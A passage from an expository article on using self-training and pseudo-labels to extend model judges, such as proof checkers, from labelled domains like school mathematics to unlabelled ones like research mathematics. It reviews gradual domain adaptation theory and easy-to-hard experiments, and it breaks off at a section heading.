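# Using labels from a reliable domain to train models for cases nobody has labelled

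## The basic procedure and the problem it is meant to solve

A machine-learning model usually learns to classify things from examples labelled with the right answer. People can supply these labels for only some cases. One way to get more is to train a model on the cases people can label, have it label further cases, and train a new model on those labels. Engineers have used versions of this procedure since the 1960s, mostly to save labour. A more ambitious use is to produce models that can assess work their human supervisors cannot.

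Models that check solutions to school mathematics problems work well. One listed in *OPV* (2025), a paper on models that check long chains of reasoning, gave the right verdict on 97.8% of solutions to grade-school word problems, 95.6% on a set of high-school competition problems and 92.7% on a set of olympiad problems. Suppose its owners now want it to check research mathematics. School problems have answer keys, but at best a handful of specialists could say whether the proof of a new theorem holds. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set for such checkers, points out that checkers matter more for open-ended problems, because there is no known answer to compare with. Meanwhile, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, according to *AI in math*, a tracker kept by the research group Epoch AI.

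A label is the answer attached to a case, in this example "correct" or "flawed" for a solution. The ground truth is the correct label, whether or not anyone knows it. If a published proof has a gap that no reader has noticed, its label is "correct" but the ground truth is "flawed". The source domain is the range of cases that have trustworthy labels, here school mathematics. The target domain is the range of cases that lack such labels and to which the owners want to extend the checker, here research mathematics. A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it later has to handle. There are several here, because research proofs are longer, use other concepts and contain different kinds of errors. The checker is a judge, meaning a model that scores or classifies the work of other models. Judges that score answers while another model is in training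 are called reward models, those that check correctness are called verifiers, and those that watch a system in operation for misconduct are called monitors.

A judge often gives a score rather than just a verdict, and that score can be evaluated for calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives proofs a 90% chance of being correct, about nine in ten of them are. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sound proof gets a higher score than a randomly chosen flawed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives every flawed proof 90% and every sound one 99%. Measuring either property directly requires a sample of cases with known ground truth, which the target domain lacks.

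Model checkers become less accurate as the mathematics gets more advanced. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, each with an expert verdict. The best model, a version of GPT-5.5, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. These figures probably exaggerate the drop in accuracy, because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which an automatic checker wavered and discarded the easy ones. At research level the samples are tiny. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs with expert verdicts, and an ordinary model check caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. That isn't bad, but the errors it missed were false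 statements, presented in a rigorous-looking format, about areas of mathematics where the model was weak. Such errors are likely to become more common as the mathematics gets more advanced.

### The loop

The procedure for getting from the source domain to the target domain runs as follows.

1. Train a model on source-domain cases with trusted labels.
2. Have that model label new cases, preferably ones that still resemble the source. These are pseudo-labels: labels that a model assigns and that then serve as training data as if they were correct.
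3. Discard the pseudo-labels that look unreliable, usually the ones with low confidence. This step is filtering.
4. Train a new model on the trusted labels together with the surviving pseudo-labels.
5. Let the new model take over the labelling, move a little further towards the target domain, and go back to step 2.

The model that assigns the pseudo-labels is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. If the teacher is an earlier version of the student, this is called self-training.

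Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the method, write the student's training objective as a sum. Leaving out a term that penalises complexity, the student minimises

(average loss on trusted labels) + γ × (average loss on pseudo-labels)

where the loss is a penalty for disagreeing with a label and γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Nothing in this sum refers to the ground truth of the new cases. Where the teacher is wrong, the student gets a better score for being wrong in the same way. If the teacher's mistakes fall at random this may do little harm, since they pull the student in no particular direction. A systematic error, one that recurs across similar cases, is worse, because the student can learn it like any other rule.

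Developers of language models now run single passes of this kind on a very large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open-source models, describes a collection of about 250 million mathematics problems with solutions written by two existing models. The developers dropped solutions that exceeded a length limit or contained stray formatting, which tests whether a solution finished but not whether it is correct. Another part of the training data consisted of writing tasks with requirements such as a word limit. A program could check every requirement, and the developers kept only the responses that passed. This second kind of filter needs a mechanical test of correctness, which research proofs written in ordinary prose don't have.

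### What retraining has to add

A much simpler option, called plain transfer, is to use the model from step 1 on the target domain as it is. This requires no extra effort and may work quite well if the model was broadly trained, so good performance on the target domain doesn't by itself show that the loop helps. The loop has to outperform the step-1 model on the same target cases.

It is not obvious that a student trained on its teacher's labels should outperform the teacher. A student flexible enough to fit every pseudo-label would reproduce its teacher. Amini and colleagues give this as the reason for labelling only a portion of the cases in each round. They say that if the first model labels everything at once, the retrained classifier performs no better than the first. This is too strong as a general rule, as the neural network results below show. Any gain has to come from something other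 than the teacher's labels alone. The filter may keep a set of labels that is more accurate than the average. The new cases may fall into natural clusters, so that a few correct labels in a cluster are enough to determine the rest. The student may already have learned something relevant in earlier training, or have access to evidence the teacher didn't use.

### Directions of extension

The labelled cases (the source domain) can differ from the unlabelled ones (the target domain) in several ways. The cases may come to look different over time while the question stays the same, as when a spam filter trained on last year's mail is used on this year's. If the change is gradual enough, a theorem limits how much error can build up along the way. The two domains can also differ in difficulty, as math word problems differ from olympiad problems, and olympiad problems from research.

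When the new cases come from a different subject or task, there may be no sequence of small steps leading to them, such as from algebra to topology or from writing proofs to checking them. A model that does well at one task may do badly at a related one. In tests by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second among the models tested at writing undergraduate-level proofs but last at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

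The remaining direction concerns the model being trained rather than the cases. The student may be more capable than the source of its labels, in which case developers hope for weak-to-strong generalisation, where the student outperforms its weaker teacher. Real projects tend to combine these directions. A checker trained on school exercises and then used on research papers has to assess harder arguments in unfamiliar subjects, partly written by newer models that make new kinds of errors. An experiment that succeeds along one direction is therefore weak evidence about a move along all of them.

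### Labels that cost too much and labels nobody can give

Many labels are missing only because they are expensive to get. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA olympiad, with errors planted in the solutions. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other, so expert labels are better for now. But on a scale from 0 to 7, the two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. For harder problems, only a few individuals can supply labels. The research questions in a test called First Proof require full proofs, which can't be graded automatically, and according to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), the mathematicians who wrote the questions did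 the grading themselves. Experts' own answers can also be wrong at this level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a revision of a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians had written and vetted, addressed errors in 42% of them.

Proof assistants such as Lean check formal proofs line by line, and their results can serve as ground truth. But someone first has to translate the theorem into the formal language, and if the translation is wrong, a correct proof establishes a different statement from the one intended. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed 50 statements from a leading journal, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations.

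When labels are expensive, a research group can still buy some, even if they are imperfect. A few hundred expert verdicts from the far end of the target domain would be enough to distinguish a large improvement over plain transfer from no improvement. This is impossible when no supervisor can give the labels, as with a very long machine-written proof whose methods no living specialist can follow. The proof is either sound or not, so there is a ground truth, but nobody has access to it. Some questions may have no ground truth at all, and better training cannot make a judge converge on a correct label for them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of models that review scientific papers, left out judgements of novelty and significance because they are hard to quantify and generally have no clear ground truth.

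AI judges can make it possible, though still laborious, for people to label cases they could not have labelled unaided. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify checked eleven preprints that OpenAI had released, each on a central problem, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed them. Experts confirmed the mistakes once the checker had pointed them out, and the main conclusions survived revision. Confirming an error that has already been located is often much easier than finding one in a long proof, so people can check the errors a judge flags even if they could not have found them themselves.

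A review that finds no errors gives an expert nothing specific to check. The same work describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after OSVerify found a major error. Three reviews by other AI systems found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Without that finding, the three reviews would have seemed to confirm the proof, and an expert who wanted to check them would have had to read all of it.

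### Early history

*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown but fixed pattern in noise. The machine converges to the best possible detector if a teacher tells it when the pattern is present. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output. In any practical case, the self-taught machine performs almost as well as the best detector, though it does not converge to it.

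Thirty years later, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* applied the idea to words with two meanings. Its main example was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in a large body of text. Yarowsky picked one word to indicate each meaning, "life" for the organism and "manufacturing" for the factory, and labelled the occurrences near either word, which were 2% of the total. A simple classifier learned from these which other nearby words went with each meaning, then labelled the rest. It kept the labels above a confidence threshold for the next round of training and removed any that later fell below it. The method also used the fact that a word rarely changes its meaning within one document. Starting from only a few seed words, it averaged 96.5% accuracy over twelve words, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples.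 The comparison slightly favours Yarowsky's method, because the hand-trained classifier didn't use the one-meaning-per-document rule. Without that rule, Yarowsky's method scored 95.5%.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used two classifiers in the loop. The task was to recognise the home pages of university courses. One classifier learned from the words on each page and the other from the words in links pointing to it, and each labelled new pages for a shared training set. With 12 labelled pages to start from, this procedure cut the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%, averaged over five random splits of one collection of 1,051 pages.

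Their theory rests on two assumptions. Each view must be enough to determine the label, and the views must be independent of each other once the label is fixed. Given independence, the course pages that the link classifier misses are worded no differently from the ones it catches. Its mistakes may be thoroughly systematic as far as links go, but to a classifier that reads only page text they amount to random noise. Let *p* be the share of pages that are course pages, *c* the share that the link classifier flags, and *q* the share of flagged pages that really are course pages. Then

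miss rate + false-alarm rate = 1 − *c*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

which is below 1 whenever flagged pages are richer in course pages than average. That is sufficient. If the page classifier belongs to a type that can learn despite random noise, it can reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled pages alone. On an evenly split collection (*p* = *c* = 0.5), a link classifier that is right only 60% of the time (*q* = 0.6) gives a sum of 0.8 and would do. Blum and Mitchell took the strength of this result as a reason to doubt the independence assumption, and it is easy to see why: it lets one faint hint settle an entire problem.

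The term "pseudo-label" became established in work on neural networks with Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013). Lee trained a network on handwritten digits and, at every update, gave each unlabelled image in use the class the network currently rated most probable, without filtering any out. The weight of the pseudo-labels started at zero and rose during training. Pseudo-labels reduced the error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled images, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. Labelling everything can therefore help, at least when the labels keep changing during training. Lee explained that the pseudo-labels push the boundary between classes into regions with few images, which is where it should lie if the classes form separate clusters.

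Lee's labelled digits and Blum and Mitchell's labelled pages were random draws from the same collection as the unlabelled ones, so neither experiment involved a distribution shift. Yarowsky's came closer, because his starting examples all contained a telltale word and the classifier had to label sentences that didn't. It did this through documents that contained both kinds of sentence. For example, one document mentioned "plant and animal life" in one sentence and "plant cells" in another. The word "life" identified the meaning of "plant" in the first sentence, and the one-meaning-per-document rule extended that label to the second. The classifier could then use "cell" as a clue in documents where "life" never appeared.

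## Passing labels along a gradual shift

Yarowsky's classifier got from sentences with the word "life" to sentences without it through documents that contained both kinds. When a domain changes slowly, the data from intermediate stages can serve the same purpose. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies how far labels can be passed along in this way. Its main real-world example is a collection of yearbook portraits of high-school seniors, which a model has to classify as male or female. A model trained on portraits from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years, but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Fashion and photography had changed a lot by then, though probably not much from one year to the next.

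### Retraining at every step

Their method, gradual self-training, takes the self-training loop through a series of unlabelled sets, in the right order, that ends with the target domain. The sets along the way are the intermediate domains. If θ₀ is the model trained on the source domain, the model for set *t* is

θₜ = the model with the lowest average loss on set *t*, using the labels from θₜ₋₁

Each round uses only the current pseudo-labels, so the trusted source labels affect later models only through the chain of teachers.

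A small example from the paper shows what the intermediate sets contribute. Every case has two coordinates. In the source domain, the positive cases lie at (1, 1) and the negative ones at (−1, −1), so either coordinate is enough to identify the class. Suppose the source model relies on the second. In the intermediate set, this coordinate has shrunk, and the cases lie at (1, ⅓) and (−1, −⅓). In the target domain, it has changed sign, and they lie at (1, −⅓) and (−1, ⅓). The source model now gets every case wrong, so all its pseudo-labels are wrong and self-training directly on the target doesn't help.

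On the intermediate set, however, the source model still labels every case correctly. The training objective favours keeping cases well away from the boundary between the classes. The second coordinate no longer separates the classes widely enough for that, so the new model has to put most of its weight on the first coordinate. It then labels every target case correctly.

### How much error can build up

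Kumar and colleagues proved their main results for linear classifiers, which compute a score *w·x* + *b* for a case *x* and label it positive if the score is above zero. The loss is 1 for a misclassified case. For a correctly classified case, it falls linearly from 1 at the boundary, where the score is zero, to 0 once the score's absolute value is at least 1. The paper limits the length of *w* to at most *R*, so a case with zero loss lies at least 1/*R* from the boundary, a distance called the margin.

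Kumar and colleagues measure the shift between one set and the next by the Wasserstein-infinity distance. The old set can be turned into the new one by moving each case to a new position, and the distance is the length of the longest move when the moves are chosen to make it as short as possible. They compute this distance separately for positive and negative cases and call the larger value ρ. If ρ is smaller than the margin, a case that started with zero loss cannot cross the boundary in one step.

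The theorem also assumes that the share of positive cases stays the same and that the cases are not too spread out. With high probability, one round of self-training then gives

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρ*R*) × old loss + α\* + a sampling term

Here α\* is the lowest loss any permitted classifier could achieve on the new set. The sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of unlabelled cases.

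The multiplier comes from cases near the boundary. A case can be on the wrong side after the shift only if it was already there or was on the correct side with a score below ρ*R*. Each of these cases had a loss of at least 1 − ρ*R* before the shift, so their share, and therefore the share of wrong pseudo-labels, is at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρ*R*. The 2 appears because wrong pseudo-labels can both make the best classifier for the new set look worse than it is and make the student look better than it is.

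For *T* steps, Kumar and colleagues derive

final loss ≤ [2/(1 − ρ*R*)]ᵀ⁺¹ × (starting loss + a sampling term)

Suppose each shift is half the margin, so ρ*R* = 0.5 and the multiplier is 4. With a starting loss of 1% and unlimited unlabelled data, the bound is 4³ × 1% = 64% after two steps. After three steps it is 256%, which is empty because the loss cannot exceed 100%. Applying the one-step bound repeatedly gives a somewhat tighter result. If α\* is also 1%, the bound is 5%, 21% and 85% after one, two and three steps, and becomes empty at the fourth. Smaller steps don't help much either. The multiplier never falls below 2, so with a starting loss of 1% the *T*-step bound is empty from the sixth step on, however small the shifts are.

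Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, although the bound alone would allow much slower growth. A few positive cases start on the wrong side of the boundary, and the rest are on the right side, some distance from it. In one step, some of the correctly classified cases move closer to the boundary. In the next they cross it, and the model labels them negative from then on. Retraining doesn't move the boundary, because moving it to keep the approaching cases on the positive side would contradict the negative labels the model has already given to the misclassified ones. More cases cross each time, so the error roughly doubles every two steps. A starting error of 1% becomes 1.5% after two steps, 2.5% after four and 16.5% after ten, even though a classifier that gets every case right exists throughout.

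This is a worst case, since the number of cases approaching the boundary also has to keep doubling. Without any shift, that number can't keep doubling. Self-training may still add to the loss, but each round adds no more than the starting loss, so a loss of 1% can reach at most 11% after ten rounds. The exponential growth comes from new cases arriving near a boundary that earlier errors keep from moving.

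Errors need not build up at all if the data have more structure. Another theorem assumes that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, and that the centres of the clouds stay far apart compared with how far they move at each step. If the first classifier is close to the best one and unlabelled data are unlimited, the method finds the best classifier at every step. The theorem also assumes that each round finds the best solution near the previous one, but Kumar and colleagues did not show that ordinary training does this.

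### Regularisation and hard labels

Regularisation means any restriction that keeps a model simple, such as the limit on the length of *w*. It matters mostly when data are scarce in ordinary training, but in gradual self-training it matters even with unlimited data. Without the limit, a student can keep its teacher's boundary and multiply all the weights by a large number. Every score then matches the sign of its pseudo-label and is large enough for zero loss, so training ends with the same predictions it started from. With the limit, the student can only get larger scores by moving the boundary away from the cases, which is how it adapts to the shift.

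The pseudo-labels also have to be hard, meaning plain "positive" or "negative" rather than "70% likely to be positive". A student trained on its teacher's probabilities minimises its loss by reproducing them exactly, so training doesn't move it away from the teacher. If 70% is rounded up to "positive", the student has to change to reduce its loss. Rounding also discards the teacher's confidence, so a 51% guess counts as much as a near certainty.

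The choice of loss also matters. The hinge loss, a more common alternative, keeps rising the further a case lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few distant mislabelled cases can dominate the training. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the model gets everything wrong after two shifts. But they note that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to optimise.

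### Portraits and rotated digits

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three collections. For the portraits, they used the 2,000 oldest as the source domain, the next 14,000 as seven intermediate sets, and the 2,000 after those as the target. The second was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They rotated the source digits by 0 to 5 degrees and the target digits by 55 to 60 degrees, with 42,000 digits at steadily increasing angles in between. Each digit appeared at only one angle, so the model never saw the same image at successive rotations. The third was artificial and consisted of two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions that changed position and shape. In every round, they discarded the 10% of pseudo-labels about which the model was least confident.

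| Accuracy on the target domain | Portraits | Rotated digits | Gaussian clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 75.3% | 31.9% | 47.7% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 76.9% | 33.0% | 49.6% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled cases at once | 78.9% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% | 98.8% |

The third row is the most informative comparison, because that method used the same unlabelled cases as gradual self-training but not their order. Using the order raised accuracy by 50 percentage points on the digits and 5 on the portraits. On the portraits, gradual self-training recovered less than half of the accuracy lost between the 1930s and the 1970s. Without the confidence filter, gradual self-training scored 81.7% on the portraits and 80.3% on the digits, so most of the gain didn't depend on filtering.

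Regularisation and hard labels also mattered for neural networks. In a separate comparison, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy on the digits, but only 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels. Extra data did not make up for the lack of regularisation, since the unregularised networks were still at only about 55% in a variant with ten times as many digits.

The theory doesn't explain why the method works this well. It covers linear models, and for a source error of 2 or 3% its bound would guarantee nothing long before the seventh step. When Kumar and colleagues halved the size of the sets, which doubled the number of steps, accuracy stayed at 83.8% on the portraits and came to 90.4% on the digits. Real shifts evidently push cases towards the boundary less consistently than the theory's worst case.

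The method still has limits. In a longer run on the portraits, with 20,000 intermediate photographs instead of 14,000, accuracy on the next 2,000 photographs was 60.6%, which is better than the 56.5% from self-training directly on the target but not far above guessing. The share of girls in the photographs also changed over the years, whereas the theory assumes it stays constant.

A further experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows that the individual images must change gradually. They kept the nearly upright source digits and the strongly rotated target digits, but replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures of the two. The first intermediate set contained 5% strongly rotated digits, the next 10%, and so on. Although each set was statistically very similar to the last, gradual self-training scored 33.5%, about the same as self-training directly on the target. A model that can't read strongly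 rotated digits doesn't learn to do so by seeing a few more of them each round. The shift was not gradual in Wasserstein-infinity distance, because some digits had to jump by about 55 degrees in a single step.

### A bound that grows more slowly

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the extended version by He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, it reads, up to constants and logarithms,

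target loss ≤ source loss + *T*Δ + *T*/√*n* + 1/√(*nT*)

where Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains. This can be an ordinary Wasserstein distance, which averages over all the moves instead of taking the longest, so a few cases may jump far without ruining the bound.

The improvement depends on smoothness assumptions. He et al. assume that a small change in the input changes the model's score only a little, and that a small change in the score or the label changes the loss only a little. They also assume bounded inputs and models that are not too complex. A teacher's loss on the next domain is then at most its old loss plus a constant times the distance between the two domains. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's scores has about the same loss as the teacher, apart from sampling error, so each step adds to the loss instead of multiplying it.

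Hard labels don't fit this argument well, because rounding turns a tiny difference in score, from just below zero to just above, into the largest possible difference in label. He et al. treat rounding as a small modification of the loss function, but Kumar et al.'s doubling example depends on it. The linear bound doesn't contradict that example, because the bound applies to students that learn graded scores.

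The linear bound is also of little help in judging whether retraining is worthwhile. Its smoothness argument gives plain transfer, which uses the source model unchanged, a guarantee at least as good, because the direct distance from source to target is never longer than a path through intermediate domains. The theorem does show that, under its assumptions, gradual self-training can't do much harm. The evidence that it does better than plain transfer comes from experiments. In those by He and colleagues, going from no intermediate domains to four raised the accuracy of gradual self-training from 50.3% to 75.5% on digits rotated by 45 degrees, and from 73.3% to 82.0% on the portraits. On a table of forest data ordered by distance from water, accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 67.7%.

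The product *T*Δ is the length of the path from source to target, and it is shortest when the intermediate domains lie on the most direct route between them. But Δ compares cases together with their correct labels, so nobody can measure it where labels are missing. He and colleagues therefore assume that some representation of the cases exists in which the same features always imply the same label, so the distance depends on the features alone. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out the possibility that the correct label for the same features has changed between domains.

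### Making up missing steps

Often the intermediate cases exist but nobody knows their order, or they don't exist at all. For unordered cases, *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) describes IDOL, which sorts cases into a sequence, and TTL, which chooses intermediate domains by their difficulty and their closeness to each other. When there are no intermediate cases, a method has to generate them. The technique in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) blends a network's internal representations of source and target cases. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (Sagawa and Hino, 2022) uses normalising flows, reversible transformations that gradually turn one distribution into another.

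GOAT, the method proposed by He and colleagues, follows from the shortest-path argument. It passes the source and target cases through the first layers of a network, then pairs source cases with target cases so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. It uses points along the straight lines between partners as intermediate cases for gradual self-training.

GOAT works well between real intermediate domains. With four such domains on the rotated digits, generated cases raised accuracy from 75.5% to as much as 86.4%. With none, they lowered it from 50.3% to between 47% and 49%. He and colleagues suggest this is because the straight line doesn't follow the actual shift. In raw pixels, for example, the midpoint between an upright 7 and a rotated 7 is two faint sevens on top of each other, not a half-rotated one. A straight line exactly matches a shift in brightness, and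 on digits shifted this way accuracy rose from 40.5% to 79.1% without any real intermediate domains. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) also notes that the path gets longer when the chain of domains leaves the best route.

*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of generated cases. Earlier flow methods first estimate how densely the target cases are spread over the space of possible cases. This is hard to do from a sample, and errors in the estimate produce generated cases unlike any real ones. The paper's method avoids the estimate by moving the source cases in a series of short steps, each of which balances the distance moved against how closely the result matches a sample of target cases.

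The method reached 72.1% accuracy on digits rotated by 45 degrees, against 58.4% for the unadapted model, which slightly outperformed several earlier methods. At 60 degrees it reached 51.0%, against 36.8%. Kumar and colleagues reached 88% over a similar range with real intermediate angles. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues used compressed features instead of images, but it suggests that generated steps are a poor substitute for real ones when the shift is large. The method also assumes that a case keeps its label as it moves, so a source 4 that ends up among the target's 9s is still labelled a 4.

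### Smoother transitions between domains

Other recent work changes how the model gets from one domain to the next. Instead of switching abruptly, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, minimise

(1 − *r*) × loss on the current domain + *r* × loss on the next domain

and raise *r* from 0 to 1 during training. The model also renews its pseudo-labels batch by batch, so that later batches benefit from what it learned on earlier ones. The method reached 97.6% on rotated digits and 87.1% on the portraits, where the paper gives 83.8% and 82.6% for ordinary gradual self-training.

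Part of this comes from the rising weight. In a test on the digits with no intermediate domains, a steadily rising *r* gave 88.1% accuracy, random values gave 86.1%, and a fixed value of 0.5 gave 84.1%. Real intermediate domains had a larger effect. In another set of runs on the digits, accuracy was between 81% and 84% with none and about 96% with one. Wang and colleagues say their method relies heavily on good intermediate domains and smooth transitions, and they tested it only on images and tables.

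*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) treats the shift as a continuous flow. The model learns in which direction, and how fast, the representation of a case moves from one domain to the next. To keep the meaning of the representations from drifting, it also moves the labelled source cases to the current domain and checks that the original classifier still labels them correctly. Every step therefore uses the trusted labels, which ordinary gradual self-training drops after the first round.

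Their method scored 97.0% on the rotated digits and 87.6% on the portraits, about level with dynamic weighting. Removing the label check lowered accuracy more than removing any other component, by 2.3 percentage points on average and 2.8 on the portraits. The check shows only that source cases keep their labels after the model has moved them, not that they have landed among real target cases of the same class. Huang and colleagues also varied the position of a single intermediate domain between 0 and 60 degrees. Accuracy was highest and most stable when the domain lay near the midpoint. Domains close to either end helped less because they left one large step.

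### A sequence of cases for a judge

All of these experiments used pictures or tables whose correct labels the researchers knew, so they could measure the result. Moving a checker from school mathematics to research mathematics is harder. Adding a few more research proofs to the school problems in each round would repeat the failed experiment with the mixed digits. The sets in between need cases that are themselves intermediate, perhaps undergraduate exercises, then doctoral exam problems, then lemmas from published papers. Neighbouring sets also have to be close in the features the checker uses to reach its verdict. A proof may be only a little longer than those the checker handles well and still depend on a concept absent from its training data.

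The old and new clues also have to overlap. In the two-coordinate example, the clue that would remain reliable was already present while the old one still gave correct labels. Suppose a checker recognises flawed school solutions by their arithmetic slips, while flawed research proofs usually misapply a theorem. At some stage in between, many flawed proofs would have to contain both kinds of error, so that labels based on the slips could train the checker to recognise misapplied theorems. If the slips disappear before the misapplied theorems appear, the checker will pass flawed proofs as correct, and its labels will train the next checker to do the same. Huang and colleagues say their method may fail when meanings change abruptly.

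The share of flawed cases would probably change along the way, since models make more mistakes on harder problems. Flawed proofs may also change faster than sound ones as newer models make new kinds of errors. Malware detectors have a similar problem. *ADAPT* (2025) extends Kumar and colleagues' analysis to malware detection by letting malicious and harmless programs shift by different amounts. It derives a separate error bound for each class but leaves a detailed theoretical analysis to future work.

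Generated intermediate cases look less promising for proofs than for pictures. A point halfway between the representations of a school solution and a research proof may not correspond to any proof, in which case it has no correct verdict. For some judges, real cases may already form a gradual sequence. When a monitor is used on successive versions of the same AI system, its inputs shift much as the portraits do, as long as each version behaves much like the last. A new training method could interrupt this gradual shift without anyone noticing at first.

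Expert labels are especially useful partway along such a sequence. Researchers can use them to measure how much error has built up, and the judge can start again from them as a new source domain, which matters a great deal if errors multiply at each step. In mathematics, experts can still provide such labels at doctoral-exam level, where Kong and colleagues obtained expert verdicts on machine-written proofs. Beyond the last set that experts can label, the judge's accuracy depends on how far the remaining cases shift and whether the same features still indicate a flaw, neither of which can be determined from unlabelled proofs.

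## Passing labels up a scale of difficulty

Cases can be ordered by difficulty, just as portraits can be ordered by year and rotated digits by angle. An eleven-digit sum is only slightly harder than a ten-digit one. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this to extend a model from 16-digit sums to 100-digit sums without supplying correct answers to any of the longer ones.

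Most of their models were small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer usually does badly on problems much longer than those it learned from, but it often gets slightly longer ones right. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on correct answers up to some level of difficulty. They then had it answer 50,000 problems one level higher and trained it further with these answers as pseudo-labels. The retrained model answered problems at the next level, and so on. In each round, half of the training examples came from the newest batch. The other half came from all the earlier data, including the millions of correctly labelled examples, which gradual self-training would have dropped.

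### Sums, products and mazes

| Task | Correct labels up to | Reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Forward addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | Length and agreement |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Agreement |

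In reverse addition, numbers start with their last digit, so 123 becomes 321. A transformer writes its answer from left to right, so in this format each new digit depends on only a small, fixed part of the input. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to 100 digits. Reaching that length took more than 80 rounds, far more than the exponential bound for gradual shifts could cover.

Forward addition, which keeps the digits in their normal order, is harder because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the far end of the sum. Without a filter, performance collapsed after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues had noticed that wrong answers to unfamiliar problems were often too short because the model had left something out, so they discarded any answer more than two digits shorter than the longest answer in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% on sums of up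 to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

These figures are for random sums, in which a carry rarely passes through many digits. After ten rounds, when the models had reached 19 digits, Lee and colleagues also tested them on sums chosen for their long chains of carries. On sums with 20 carries in a row, the reverse-addition model was still nearly perfect, but the forward-addition model got 80% right. A high average can hide much lower accuracy on a rare type of case.

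For multiplication, the models wrote out the intermediate steps. Going straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6-digit problems worked badly, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. Without filtering, a model still got only 13.7% of 6-by-6 products right after seven rounds. Filtering by length helped, and filtering by agreement between models helped more. With both filters, accuracy was nearly perfect on 6-by-6 products after seven rounds and on 9-by-9 products after 31.

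The mazes had no loops, and the model received each one as a list of points and their connections. Without a filter, the labels got worse from round to round. Keeping only the answers that three separately trained models agreed on prevented this. In a second version, the mazes grew by three points per round while the path stayed at nine moves, and more than 99.7% of the labels that passed the agreement filter were correct.

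A program can easily check a path through such a maze, so Lee and colleagues could compare agreement between models with checking the paths directly. Checking that every move followed a connection helped much more than checking that the path ended in the right place. Agreement worked about as well as both checks together, although it used no information about the maze.

### Why agreement worked so well

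On 5-by-6 products, five separately trained models were right 31% of the time on average. When at least four of them gave the same answer, it was correct 93.3% of the time. This filter removed most of the wrong answers by discarding the products on which fewer than four models agreed, without making the models any better at these problems.

A long multiplication can go wrong in so many ways that models making independent random mistakes will almost never produce the same wrong answer. The 6.7% of errors that survived must have been partly systematic. Most of the wrong answers that passed the vote were too short because the models had skipped steps. The length filter can catch these, which explains why the two filters worked best together.

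Lee and colleagues also tested whether the models had to be separate. A single model trained on five times as many pseudo-labels, without a vote, did even worse than one trained on the usual number. Five models trained on one shared set of pseudo-labels did worse on larger products than five trained on separate sets. It made little difference whether the models had started from the same correctly labelled examples. The models apparently need to keep learning from different data for their agreement to remain informative.

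### Error avalanches

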